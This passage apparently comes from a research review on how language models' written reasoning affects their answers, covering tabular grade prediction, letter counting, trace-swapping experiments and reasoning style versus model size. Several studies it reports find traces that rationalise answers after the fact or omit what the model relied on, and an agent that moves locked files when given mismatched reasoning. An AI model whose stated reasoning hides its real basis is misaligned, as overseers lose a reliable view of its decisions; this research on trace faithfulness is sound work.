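The objection applies to the answers that the researchers ranked by length, where only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse anyway. It is much weaker when the researchers set the token budget themselves, and four models got worse in that setup. But telling a model to use every token may push it to find significance in every feature. When Gema and colleagues told the models that they needn't use the whole budget, the Claude models still got worse when given no examples, but Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined less than before, so pressure to keep writing seems to account for part of the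 effect.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also links naturally longer reasoning to errors, but the errors it describes are incoherent, meaning that they vary from one attempt to the next. Averaging several answers would reduce these errors, but not the ones caused by Opus 4's consistent reliance on sleep as a predictor.

### Why worked examples help

With worked examples, every model's error was lower, and only o3-mini's still rose with longer reasoning. Opus 4's correlations moved close to those of the ideal forecast at every reasoning budget.

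The traces suggest how. Opus 4 had to predict the grade of a student who studied 9.5 hours a day, slept 5.4 and reported high stress. The examples in the prompt included a student with 9.4 hours of study, 5.2 of sleep and high stress, whose grade was 8.98. Opus 4 picked this student as the closest match and predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with the largest reasoning budget. The real grade was also 8.98. The example showed a high grade alongside short sleep and high stress, which would otherwise seem likely to lower it.

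Examples also show the scale. Another student in the same prompt studied 6.4 hours and had a grade of 7.78, so three more hours of study corresponded to 1.2 more points. Such examples help a model get the average and the spread right, so the lower error isn't all due to a better choice of features.

*TabSieve* (2026) trains models to select relevant rows of a table before predicting a missing value, and it describes a similar contrast. Its model works entirely from general knowledge when it has no examples, but when given some, it first infers how the features are related and then selects a few rows as evidence.

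Telling a model which feature matters worked less well. Gema and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying study hours are often the strongest predictor of academic results. All the models they tested except Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B still got worse with longer reasoning. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance on study hours, but that explanation doesn't fit the data well, since study hours alone predict grades better than any of the models did without examples. It seems at least as likely that the models misjudged how many points an hour of study is worth. The added sentence doesn't give that number, just as the general warnings to forecasters didn't tell them how often trends end.

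In a further test, Gema and colleagues built a dataset in which the examples could mislead. Across all students, more study went with higher grades (a correlation of 0.63), but within each subgroup it went with lower ones (about −0.96). The error depended on where the examples came from:

| Source of the examples | Error |
|---|---|
| The student's own subgroup | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| A mixture of subgroups | 0.5 to 0.65 |
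| A different subgroup | 1.2 to 1.5 |

Changing the examples changed the error so much that it is good evidence the models based their predictions on them. Reasoning length made no noticeable difference between about 100 and 20,000 tokens, so longer reasoning did not make up for examples from the wrong subgroup. Those examples are like the values from before a regime shift.

### Reading a table and weighing its columns

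Opus 4's longest trace on the student with nine hours of activity mentioned every feature in the record. But the record had no information about how the features relate to grades, so inspecting it further could only produce more reasons for or against a high grade. Using the data carefully requires weighting the features correctly as well as reading them all, and a long trace isn't evidence that the model did either.

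In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested how well a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, could read a single column and how well it could combine several. They gave it tables of labelled rows and asked it to classify new rows without tools. When one column contained the answer, the model found and copied it almost perfectly, even among 60 others. When it had to combine columns, its accuracy fell as their number grew. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

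Lack of information doesn't explain the decline. The researchers also took data with two columns and replaced them with up to 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. Opus 4.6 got rapidly worse, while the eight classical methods they compared it with stayed level or improved.

With two columns, the model's predictions agreed with simple distance-based methods on up to 91.6% of points. Such methods classify a case by the labelled cases closest to it, much as Opus 4 did with the students. The grades task has only seven features apart from the ID number, so worked examples may not work as well on wide tables. Opus 4.6's traces also did not reliably show how it made its predictions. In some it said it would guess, and in others it stated rules that its answers did not follow.

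*TopBench* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-Thinking. When asked to predict something about a hypothetical fruit or patient, the model sometimes searched the table entry by entry for an exact match, although none existed. The search made its trace long, and it never got to the prediction.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the grades task on models from 2026, so it is unknown whether longer reasoning still makes current models rely more on sleep when predicting grades. Garnelo and Czarnecki show that Opus 4.6 still had difficulty weighing many features, but they didn't vary the length of its reasoning.

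Work on other tasks suggests that longer reasoning can still make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) associates extended reasoning with abandoning correct answers, and finds that stopping at a moderate budget saves computation at similar accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning can lower performance on questions that depend on stored knowledge. Predicting a grade without examples is similar, because the model must rely on its training for anything it needs that isn't in the record.

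*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra reasoning helps most when it explores different relevant approaches and the model has a reliable way to judge them. In the grades task, the model can judge its approaches against the worked examples. For instance, it can test the guess that short sleep lowers grades by finding a student who sleeps little and checking that student's grade.

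## How written reasoning uses the input

In the grades task, nobody can say exactly how much an extra hour of study should change each prediction. Counting is easier to analyse because every item should add the same amount to the total. An experimenter can measure how much each item influenced a model's answer and compare that with the correct amount.

### Which letter appeared more often?

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The main version had 40 letters and a narrow margin, such as 22 to 18. The models could answer only after the last letter. The researchers continued each conversation from that point twice, once with an immediate answer and once with a reasoning trace before the answer.

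To measure influence, they coded each letter as +1 for one target, −1 for the other and 0 for anything else. They took the difference between the scores a model gave to the two possible answers as its preference, and fitted this equation across many sequences:

preference = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Here xᵢ is the code of the letter in position i, and the weight wᵢ shows how far a target letter in that position shifts the preference towards the target. The fit uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, to keep chance patterns from producing extreme estimates. A perfect counter has 40 equal weights, while a model that uses only the last letter has one large weight and 39 zeros.

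Unequal weights can reverse the answer. Suppose six As are followed by four Bs. With equal weights, the answer is A. A discounted average with γ = 0.7 gives each letter 0.7 times the weight of the next one. If the last letter has weight 1, the Bs total about 2.5 and the As about 0.7, so the answer is B.

Without thinking, the models gave a little extra weight to the first letter, hardly any to the middle of the sequence, and a great deal to the last few letters. Their probabilities for the correct answer scored slightly worse than assigning 50% to each letter, except at the two widest margins. With thinking, the models weighted the letters nearly equally, and their scores improved at every sequence length and margin.

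Equal weights are correct here because the order of the letters doesn't matter. For the series that jumps from 100 to 140, equal weights produce the mistaken forecast of 110, the mean. The experiment therefore shows that written reasoning can bring a whole list into the answer, but not that it finds the right weights when they depend on the data.

The final step attended mostly to the first and last letters whether or not the model thought first, so thinking did not work by spreading attention more evenly at the moment of answering. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model went through the letters in order and wrote down intermediate counts, and the final answer attended partly to those counts. The researchers chose these traces as illustrations, though they report that most others looked similar. Attention also doesn't prove influence, and they acknowledge that the network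 may have already formed a count while reading and that the trace may only have made it easier to use.

Practice did not make up for the lack of a trace. When the models played ten games in one conversation and were told after each one whether they were right, their immediate answers became more confident but less accurate, and depended even more on the last letter. All seven models are fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token, so larger ones may count better without a trace.

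### Listing records one at a time

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence about the mechanism in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They altered the inside of the network while it counted short records scattered through long passages of unrelated text. In one version, a passage of about 10,000 tokens contained ten records, each giving a score for either a city or a flower, and the model had to count only the records of one kind.

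| Correct counts of one category | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30% | 62% |

The true count was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 equally often, so always answering 5 would score 20%. Without thinking, neither model did much better than that. The researchers could not parse 16 of Gemma's 300 answers with thinking, but this explains only part of its lower score. Its accuracy generally fell as the count rose.

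A simple formula explains why reasoning can help one model much more than another. If a model misses each record with probability e, independently of the others, it counts N records correctly with probability

(1 − e)ᴺ

A model that misses one record in twenty counts nine records correctly about 63% of the time, while one that misses one in two hundred does so about 96% of the time. Longer passages make records harder to find. When a passage contained five records, thinking raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 100% at 1,000 tokens, but only from 33% to 43% at 20,000 tokens.

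Shan and colleagues describe a cycle with three stages, and they tested each by intervening on the simpler task of counting every record.

In the first stage, retrieval, certain attention heads focus on the next record in the passage just before the trace lists an item. When the researchers disabled these heads, the rate of failing to list the right record next rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 and 7 points.

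The model then updates its place in the list. The researchers copied the network's internal state at one listed item onto the item before it, which should make the model act as if it were one record further along. The model skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. When they copied an item's state onto itself, the model skipped a record in 0 trials with Qwen and 2 with Gemma.

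Finally, the models use the trace to produce the answer. Once the trace was finished, the researchers blanked out the network's representations of the records in the passage. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they blanked out the trace instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

So by the time these models gave a count, they depended on what they had written and hardly at all on the original records. This works well if the model has listed every record in its trace. If it has missed one, its answer will be wrong unless it goes back to the passage before finishing.

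### Reasoning written for a different history

If a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, the answer should also follow a trace that doesn't fit the data. *Computation, Not Memory*, the study of agents that must respect file locks, includes a direct test of this. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. The researchers made pairs of histories identical except for whether one file was locked at the start. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and the researchers then swapped the two traces.

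| Actual state of the file | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B moved it | Qwen3.5-9B moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked file | 0 of 114 | 0 of 104 |
| Locked | Unlocked file | 43 of 114 | 41 of 104 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked file | 45 of 114 | 41 of 104 |

When the reasoning was held fixed, changing the history affected whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs, so the true lock value in the prompt had almost no effect on the command. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way when the lock changed partway through the history. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the wrong reasoning trace and in 4 with its own trace. Swapping traces made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B in this harder version, but that model rarely moved the file with either trace.

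The content of the reasoning and its conclusion both mattered. Qwen3-8B issued forbidden commands in 47% of attempts when its trace was replaced with an equal number of dots, compared with 49% with no reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. But editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in only one pair. This makes the test of changing 140 to 160 in a forecasting trace harder to interpret. If the forecast stays the same, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have followed a later line that the experimenter left unchanged.

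Notes from earlier turns can also go out of date. In one set of 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed its notes. With fresh reasoning and the notes in place, it still moved the file in 21. In repeated forecasting, a remark such as "the series averages about 100" could plausibly mislead a model in the same way after the series jumps.

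Together with the counting results, this suggests that a shortcut written into a trace can keep the data from affecting the answer. If a model averages sixteen values in its trace, concludes that the forecast is 110, and then takes its answer from that conclusion, the four values of 140 in the prompt may have no further influence. This is an inference, because none of these experiments had a model choose between an average and a recent level.

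*TimeOmni-o1* (2026) reports the closest test on numerical forecasts, using a system in which a language model writes an instruction for a forecasting network. The researchers replaced the instruction's statement of the forecast's relative magnitude with five others, from lowest to highest, and generated the forecast again each time. They conclude that the network uses the instruction, rather than the instruction just describing the result. But the system is designed to pass the instruction to the network, so the result doesn't settle how far an ordinary model relies on its own written reasoning.

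### Forecasts that exist before the reasoning

Other experiments, by contrast, seem to show that the trace adds little to an answer the model has already reached. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati and colleagues studied two models trained to answer questions about news events, such as where a court will hold a hearing. The prompt usually includes five news articles. The model reasons, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

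The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section to make the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning. On the main test set of 302 questions, this immediate answer matched the model's most common answer with reasoning 67% of the time. The model's stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 72%.

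The team trained probes on the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, to predict whether its final answer would be correct. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without changing the network. A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, gave a correct answer a higher score than an incorrect one about 76% of the time. The model's stated confidence after reasoning did no better.

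In the source-removal test, the researchers removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons across 354 questions. They measured how far the stated probability moved and how much the trace's wording changed, beyond the usual variation between repeated traces. The probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these (23%), the wording changed no more than it would by chance.

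That share may be too high. Each probability was an average of only three answers, so some of the five-point changes could be random. The measure of wording could also miss a small but important edit, since changing one number leaves most of a trace intact. But the probes give some independent support. Their estimates moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of all cases and in 79% of the 107 where the trace had not changed.

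A reader of the traces could usually tell when the model had relied on a misleading article that the researchers inserted, but could miss its reliance on a genuine one. The model adopted the misleading article's claim and openly cited the article on 81% of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

### First guesses and long traces

An immediate answer can also influence the trace without determining the final answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 64 immediate answers to each question from three reasoning models and compared them with the answer after full reasoning. On letter counting, logic and competition mathematics, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half of the questions where the immediate answers differed more from the final answer. In one simple example, the immediate answer was 2, and the model kept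 reconsidering after its reasoning gave the correct answer, 3.

Harder questions could also produce both worse guesses and longer traces. To check this, Dang and colleagues measured how long each trace took to reach its first answer and found almost no difference between the groups. They also deleted the question from a 14-billion-parameter model's prompt as soon as its trace reached an answer. This shortened the rest of the trace by 31% to 53% across five datasets. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 93.8% to 93.2% on English letter counting and rising from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

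Repeated checking is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting more information from the data. When forecasting, a model may keep writing "wait" because its calculation differs from its first guess of 110, even if the calculation was right.

The first guesses were usually poor, and reasoning often changed them. DeepSeek-R1 got 56% of letter-counting questions right when it answered immediately and 99% after reasoning. On AIME 2024, the figures were 3% and 77%. Its final answers did not depend on first guesses the way the news forecasts did.

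### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. The news forecasters were right 86% to 94% of the time when an article contained the answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when none did. Finding a stated answer in a few articles takes little step-by-step work, and if the answer isn't there, the model has little to reason from. Counting means combining many items, which these models do badly in a single pass.

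*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows the same pattern across tasks within one model. The researchers trained a probe to predict the final yes/no answer from the activations just before the trace. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B. A probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
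|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the model gained from reasoning, the less of its answer the probe could predict beforehand.

Cox and colleagues also found that a model can have an answer to a question before it writes a trace and still change that answer because of the trace. On questions about anachronisms, models seldom changed their answer when the researchers replaced the trace with dots. But when the researchers substituted a trace containing a mistake, all five models changed their answer more than half the time. Forcing an immediate answer therefore tests whether a model needs a trace, but researchers have to swap traces to test whether a trace can change the model's answer.

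How often an error in the trace leads to a wrong answer also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, inserted an error in one step, removed the later steps and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error varied between the sets, but altered numbers alone led to wrong answers in 65% of cases on multistep arithmetic from the hard set. Errors led to wrong answers less often in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason, so experiments on ordinary models may overstate how readily a reasoning model follows a bad step.

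Larger reasoning models show a similar split. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial traces, and had another model predict them from the text alone. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1 and at less similar rates for GPT-OSS.

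Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the predicted answer. This can be reconciled with the first-guess experiments, because a conflict between a guess and a calculation can be real uncertainty even if all the checking that follows leaves the answer unchanged.

Whether written reasoning produces a numerical forecast may depend on the rule the model uses. To repeat the last value, a model only needs the end of the list, which already gets most of the weight in immediate answers. The model could settle on that forecast before writing anything, and a trace about trends and seasons might not affect it. Averaging 96 values or fitting a line takes many steps, so a trace that adds up the numbers is more likely to produce the answer. An early answer is not always a shortcut, since Llama-3.2-1B adjusted to the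 switch from 300 to 700 without a trace.

### Traces as evidence of method

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a trace needs further checks before it counts as an explanation. They want evidence that changing its steps would change the answer, that the answer depends on those steps rather than a hidden factor, and that the trace leaves out no important cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they accept that a faithful trace can record a mistake.

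An analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal workings found that it added 36 and 59 by combining a calculation with a kind of lookup, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits and left out the lookup. A forecasting model could likewise describe a regression that contributed little to its prediction.

The shuffling test proposed for random series can reveal one kind of hidden shortcut, a rule that ignores the order of the earlier values, whatever reasoning the trace contains. It can't show how the network computes the forecast. Barez and colleagues list such shortcuts as detectable only from inside the network, because the trace can still be coherent, but that seems too pessimistic for forecasts.

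A trace that appears careful is probably weaker evidence of how the model made its forecast than one that openly uses a shortcut. If the model adds up sixteen values in its trace, divides by sixteen and gives 110, it has most likely averaged them. If it describes a jump and forecasts 140, it may have found the new level, or it may have repeated the last value and supplied a reason. Cox and colleagues deliberately produced such reasons by pushing a model's activations towards the answer "yes". In one case, the model then supported its wrong answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

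*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examines whether models can forecast past events as if they did not know the outcome. Reasoning models wrote the traces that best kept up this pretence, but their forecasts differed most from those made without knowing the outcome. So when a model predicts a past crash and its trace doesn't mention remembering it, the model may still have relied on memory rather than the numbers.

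Exchanging traces would be a more direct test for number series. For a series of twelve 100s and four 140s, a researcher could give the model a trace that it wrote for twelve 100s and four 180s. If the trace used the recent level, a forecast of 180 would follow the trace and one of 140 would follow the data. If it averaged the list, the corresponding forecasts would be 120 and 110. Forcing an immediate forecast would also show what the model predicts without a trace. Applied to the hyperinflation forecast that mentioned currency reform and then followed the trend, these two tests could show whether the trace led the model to follow the trend or the model had already settled on doing so when it began to write.

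## Reasoning style compared with model size

If a model's written reasoning can determine its answer, changing how the model reasons might improve its forecasts as much as using a larger model. Most published comparisons change reasoning style and model size at the same time.

### What a fair comparison requires

To measure the effect of style, an experimenter has to change the form of the traces while keeping the model's parameters fixed, and to measure the effect of size, compare models of different sizes with the same training and prompts. Comparing two commercial models doesn't isolate either effect, because they differ in training data, training method and default settings as well as in size, and their makers often don't publish the sizes.

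*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on Japanese children's riddles. On the 120 riddles that people also attempted, reasoning models got 17.6% right and other models 7.6%. A model's parameter count did not predict its accuracy, but its release date did. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so these results don't establish that reasoning matters and size doesn't. The researchers caution that an observational comparison can't explain why GPT-5, the newest model, did best. The models that Merrill and colleagues compared in the strategy game also differed in their default reasoning settings.

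Switching reasoning on and off in one model keeps the parameters fixed, as in the letter-counting experiment, but it changes the amount of reasoning more than its form. The effect can still be large. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The model tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then must name the biased one. In eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from trying the wrong buttons by only 3.0. The biased button never changes during a game, so the task doesn't test whether a model can discard old evidence.

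The prompt also has to stay the same, because it can change the traces. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B's traces on mathematics problems shrank from about 8,000 tokens to about 3,800 when the prompt contained a long input. An experimenter who gave one model 40 past values and another 400 could unintentionally change the models' reasoning style.

Even a fair test may not give a single answer. Suppose a small model gets 40% of questions right with short traces and 55% with traces that include a check of the result, while a large model gets 58% and 62%. Checking then adds 15 points for the small model and 4 for the large one, while the larger size adds 18 points with short traces and 7 with checking. Whether style matters "as much as size" depends on the starting point and on how much larger the large model is.

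### Forcing a style on a fixed model

The simplest way to change a model's reasoning style is to write the first word of its trace. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* tests this on three small models (1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters) trained on both forward-only and backtracking traces. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently produced backtracking. On four sets of mathematics problems, the opening alone changed accuracy by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8.

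The researchers also tried altered arithmetic, such as adding 66 and 50 in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. When the 8-billion-parameter model chose its own opening, it mishandled a carried digit and answered 116. When its trace began with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10, added them and converted the result back. It then repeated the sum directly in base 7 and got the correct answer, 146.

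On these problems, forcing backtracking raised performance by "up to 60%". The paper's text doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. Starting from an accuracy of 30%, a relative gain of 60% would give 48%, while a gain of 60 points would give 90%. The figure is also the largest gain the researchers found, so it is a poor guide to the typical one.

On simple factual questions, backtracking made the answers worse. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model began with "The", it immediately named Athens as the capital of Greece. When it began with "Okay", it spent several paragraphs weighing Athens against Thessaloniki and chose Thessaloniki. By default, the models mostly reasoned straight ahead on the altered arithmetic and at length on the capitals, which suited neither task.

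Because the openings changed length as well as form, some of the benefit on arithmetic may come from writing more. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, partly separated the effects of length and form. They took wrong answers from two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models and added the word "wait" so that the models would keep reasoning. In one condition, the models continued without further intervention. In the other, the researchers also steered the models' activations towards a strategy, such as rereading the problem or checking the result by a different method, which a separately trained program chose for each problem. The models corrected about 7 percentage points more of their errors with steering than without it. The largest difference was on a set of mathematics problems, where one model corrected 33% of its errors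 with steering and 21% without.

This is good evidence that the form of the extra reasoning matters, but the practical gain is smaller than it sounds. If a model gets 80% of questions right at first, correcting another 7% of its errors adds only 1.4 points to overall accuracy. Since the test included only wrong answers, it also can't show how many right answers the same steering would make wrong.

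Observing which traces do well can be misleading. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o seldom changed their plan partway through a trace, and that traces with such a change were usually less accurate. As with long traces, hard problems may cause both the changes of plan and the errors. Forcing a reasoning style avoids this confound because the experimenter decides which traces use it.

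### Training a new style at one size

Training can change a model's reasoning style more thoroughly than an opening word can. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to forecast shocks in monthly indexes of supply chain disruption. A shock is a rise in the index of at least one standard deviation of its past monthly changes. The model received recent news and the latest two values of the index, and gave the probability of a shock in the next month. The training reward depended only on the probability the model had given to what happened. The prompts didn't ask for any particular style of reasoning.

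The table compares the model before and after training on 452 later questions. Another language model judged the traces.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with an explicit forecasting model | 25% | 96% |
| Traces that mention how often shocks occur | 9% | 50% |
| Traces that revise an earlier estimate | 33% | 100% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| Shocks among the riskiest tenth of forecasts | 13% | 35% |

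GPT-5, which had no training on this task, had a Brier score of 0.120. Shocks followed only 10.4% of the test questions, so a forecaster who ignored the index and the news and always answered 14.9%, the rate of shocks in the training data, would have scored 0.095. About three-quarters of the trained model's improvement therefore only brought it level with that forecaster. The rest came from a real ability to tell risky months from safe ones, as the last row of the table shows.

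Turtel and colleagues report that the trained model often used simple rules such as persistence or mean reversion, which are similar to the last-value forecast and the mean forecast. In one example, the index had just risen by 0.28, and a further rise of more than 0.46 would count as a shock. In its trace, the trained model calculated a 35% chance of a shock if the next change was likely to be around 0.28 again, and 16% if it was likely to be around zero. It then considered the news and answered 30%. Before training, the model had called the necessary rise "a large jump", weighed the news briefly and answered 20%.

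Using a simple rule in this way can be good practice. The trace includes the assumption, the calculation that follows from it and a comparison with an alternative, so a reader can see how much the answer depends on the choice of rule. But it doesn't include a check of either rule against the data, and two values of an index can't show whether rises tend to continue. The first calculation is also labelled a random walk, although a random walk in the index would have given the second. The automated judge wouldn't have penalised this error, because it recorded only whether a forecasting model was present.

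The model may have learned from nearly 5,000 training questions which rule tends to work. If so, the rule had been tested, but only on past events. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that all their data come from after 2021, a single period of high disruption. The experiment also doesn't show that the new reasoning style caused the better forecasts, since training could have improved the probabilities and the reasoning traces separately. Giving the untrained model the trained model's traces would help settle this.

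### Size and the use of known facts

Larger models might use a shortcut less often because they know more, or because they make better use of what they know. To distinguish these explanations, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked each model for the two lengths separately, to check whether its choice agreed with its own figures.

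The models' choices often did not match their own figures, and every model would have been more accurate if it had compared the figures it gave. The choices partly followed surface cues, including which river the question named first, which was more famous, and which had stronger associations with words like "longest". The researchers balanced the questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. Order had the strongest effect, and Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based only on the cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did.

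Larger models did better, but more knowledge doesn't explain why. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate figures than some much bigger models but made worse choices. The 32-billion-parameter models relied on their figures mainly when the figures were accurate or far apart, and otherwise relied on the cues. The smallest models didn't make this distinction. If a model has only a vague idea of two rivers' lengths, guessing that the famous one is longer is reasonable, just as averaging the whole series was reasonable when noise could explain the jump.

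In the Qwen3 models, thinking before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and increased agreement between the choices and the figures by nearly as much. It also narrowed the gap between model sizes. Written reasoning therefore gave some of the benefit of a larger model, though the choices still weren't fully consistent. In many traces, the choice of river seemed to come first and the figures were added to justify it. Other traces left out the figures or reached the 1,024-token limit.

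This comparison is closer to a fair test of size than one between companies, because several of the models belong to the same families and all received the same questions. Their training still differed. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Qwen3 models learned from the outputs of Qwen3-32B.

### How style varies with size

Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between pairs of Qwen3 models' traces on the same question, then used the descriptions to guess which model had written a new trace. For Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, the guesses were right 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the subject. Models closer in size were harder to tell apart. On graduate-level science questions, the 32B model more often checked whether a method suited the problem, while the smaller ones evaluated the same information repeatedly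 or switched between theories.

To test whether these habits affected the answers, the researchers had the smaller models edit their own traces. Each model summarised its trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps according to which habits correlated with correct answers, expanded the list into a full trace, and answered from that. Accuracy rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for the models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Expanding an unedited summary did not give the same benefit, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain.

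Qwen3-1.7B got worse because summarising and expanding its trace damaged the reasoning more than the edits improved it. A small model may therefore be unable to reason in a better style even when the instructions describe it. Chen and colleagues do not claim that size causes the difference in style, since the models' training also differed.

In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the best reasoning style depends on model size. They prompted 15 open models, from 270 million to 120 billion parameters, to use each of five styles on five kinds of task. Styles that search through several possible solutions did better than simpler ones mainly on competition mathematics and a number puzzle, and only in models with more than 15 billion parameters.

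Some of this difference probably comes from formatting. On multiple-choice questions with five options, medium-sized models averaged just over 6% with their best style, although guessing would score about 20%. The researchers found that smaller models often broke the rules for presenting an answer, which a scoring program can count as an error even when the reasoning is right. The paper's results also seem to conflict, because a separate table shows Qwen-7B, one of the four medium-sized models, scoring at least 73% on these questions, which alone would put the group's average above 18%. The two parts of the study may have scored answers differently.

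That separate table is more useful here, because it changes the style while keeping the model the same. It gives Qwen-7B-Instruct's accuracy, in per cent:

| Style | Competition maths | Common sense | School maths | Number puzzle | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 24.4 | 76.4 | 92.4 | 17.6 | 40.0 |
| Short drafts | 25.6 | 81.2 | 92.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
| Symbolic sketch | 23.4 | 73.0 | 89.8 | 24.4 | 51.8 |
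| Several branches | 23.2 | 75.2 | 91.6 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| Search and backtrack | 23.4 | 79.8 | 92.0 | 15.4 | 29.4 |
| Style learned by reinforcement | 27.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 34.4 | 54.2 |

The choice of style changed scores by 22 points on logic questions, but by no more than 3 on school and competition mathematics. The bottom row shows a version that learned to choose a style for each question from rewards for correct and short answers. It averaged 58.8% across the tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best fixed style. A version trained on examples of which style to use averaged only 53.3%, so copying labels was not enough to learn to choose well. For forecasting, the ability to choose may matter more than any one style, because a stable series and one that has just jumped need different calculations.

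### Time series and changed conditions

*KairosAgent* (2026) compared 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models that went through the same training. On questions about the shape of a time series, the larger model scored higher on climate data (98% against 90%), energy data (50% against 44%) and traffic data (44% against 38%). Training often mattered more than size. The 2-billion-parameter model beat a Llama model four times as large, without that training, by 37 points on climate and 6 on energy, but lost by 5 on traffic. In *TimeOmni-o1*, reasoning lowered the forecasting system's average CRPS by about 6% compared with a version that did not reason. The version without reasoning tended to follow whatever size or duration the accompanying text stated directly.

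Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a familiar rule stops working, which neither of these projects did. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, they took 72 formulas from atmospheric and environmental science and, for each, wrote one problem in which the formula holds and another in which a single changed condition makes it fail. Some of the formulas are linear extrapolations. For example, the warming effect of carbon dioxide grows almost in a straight line for small increases but more slowly for large ones. For a doubling from 280 parts per million, the straight line gives 5.35 watts per square metre, and the correct formula gives 3.71.

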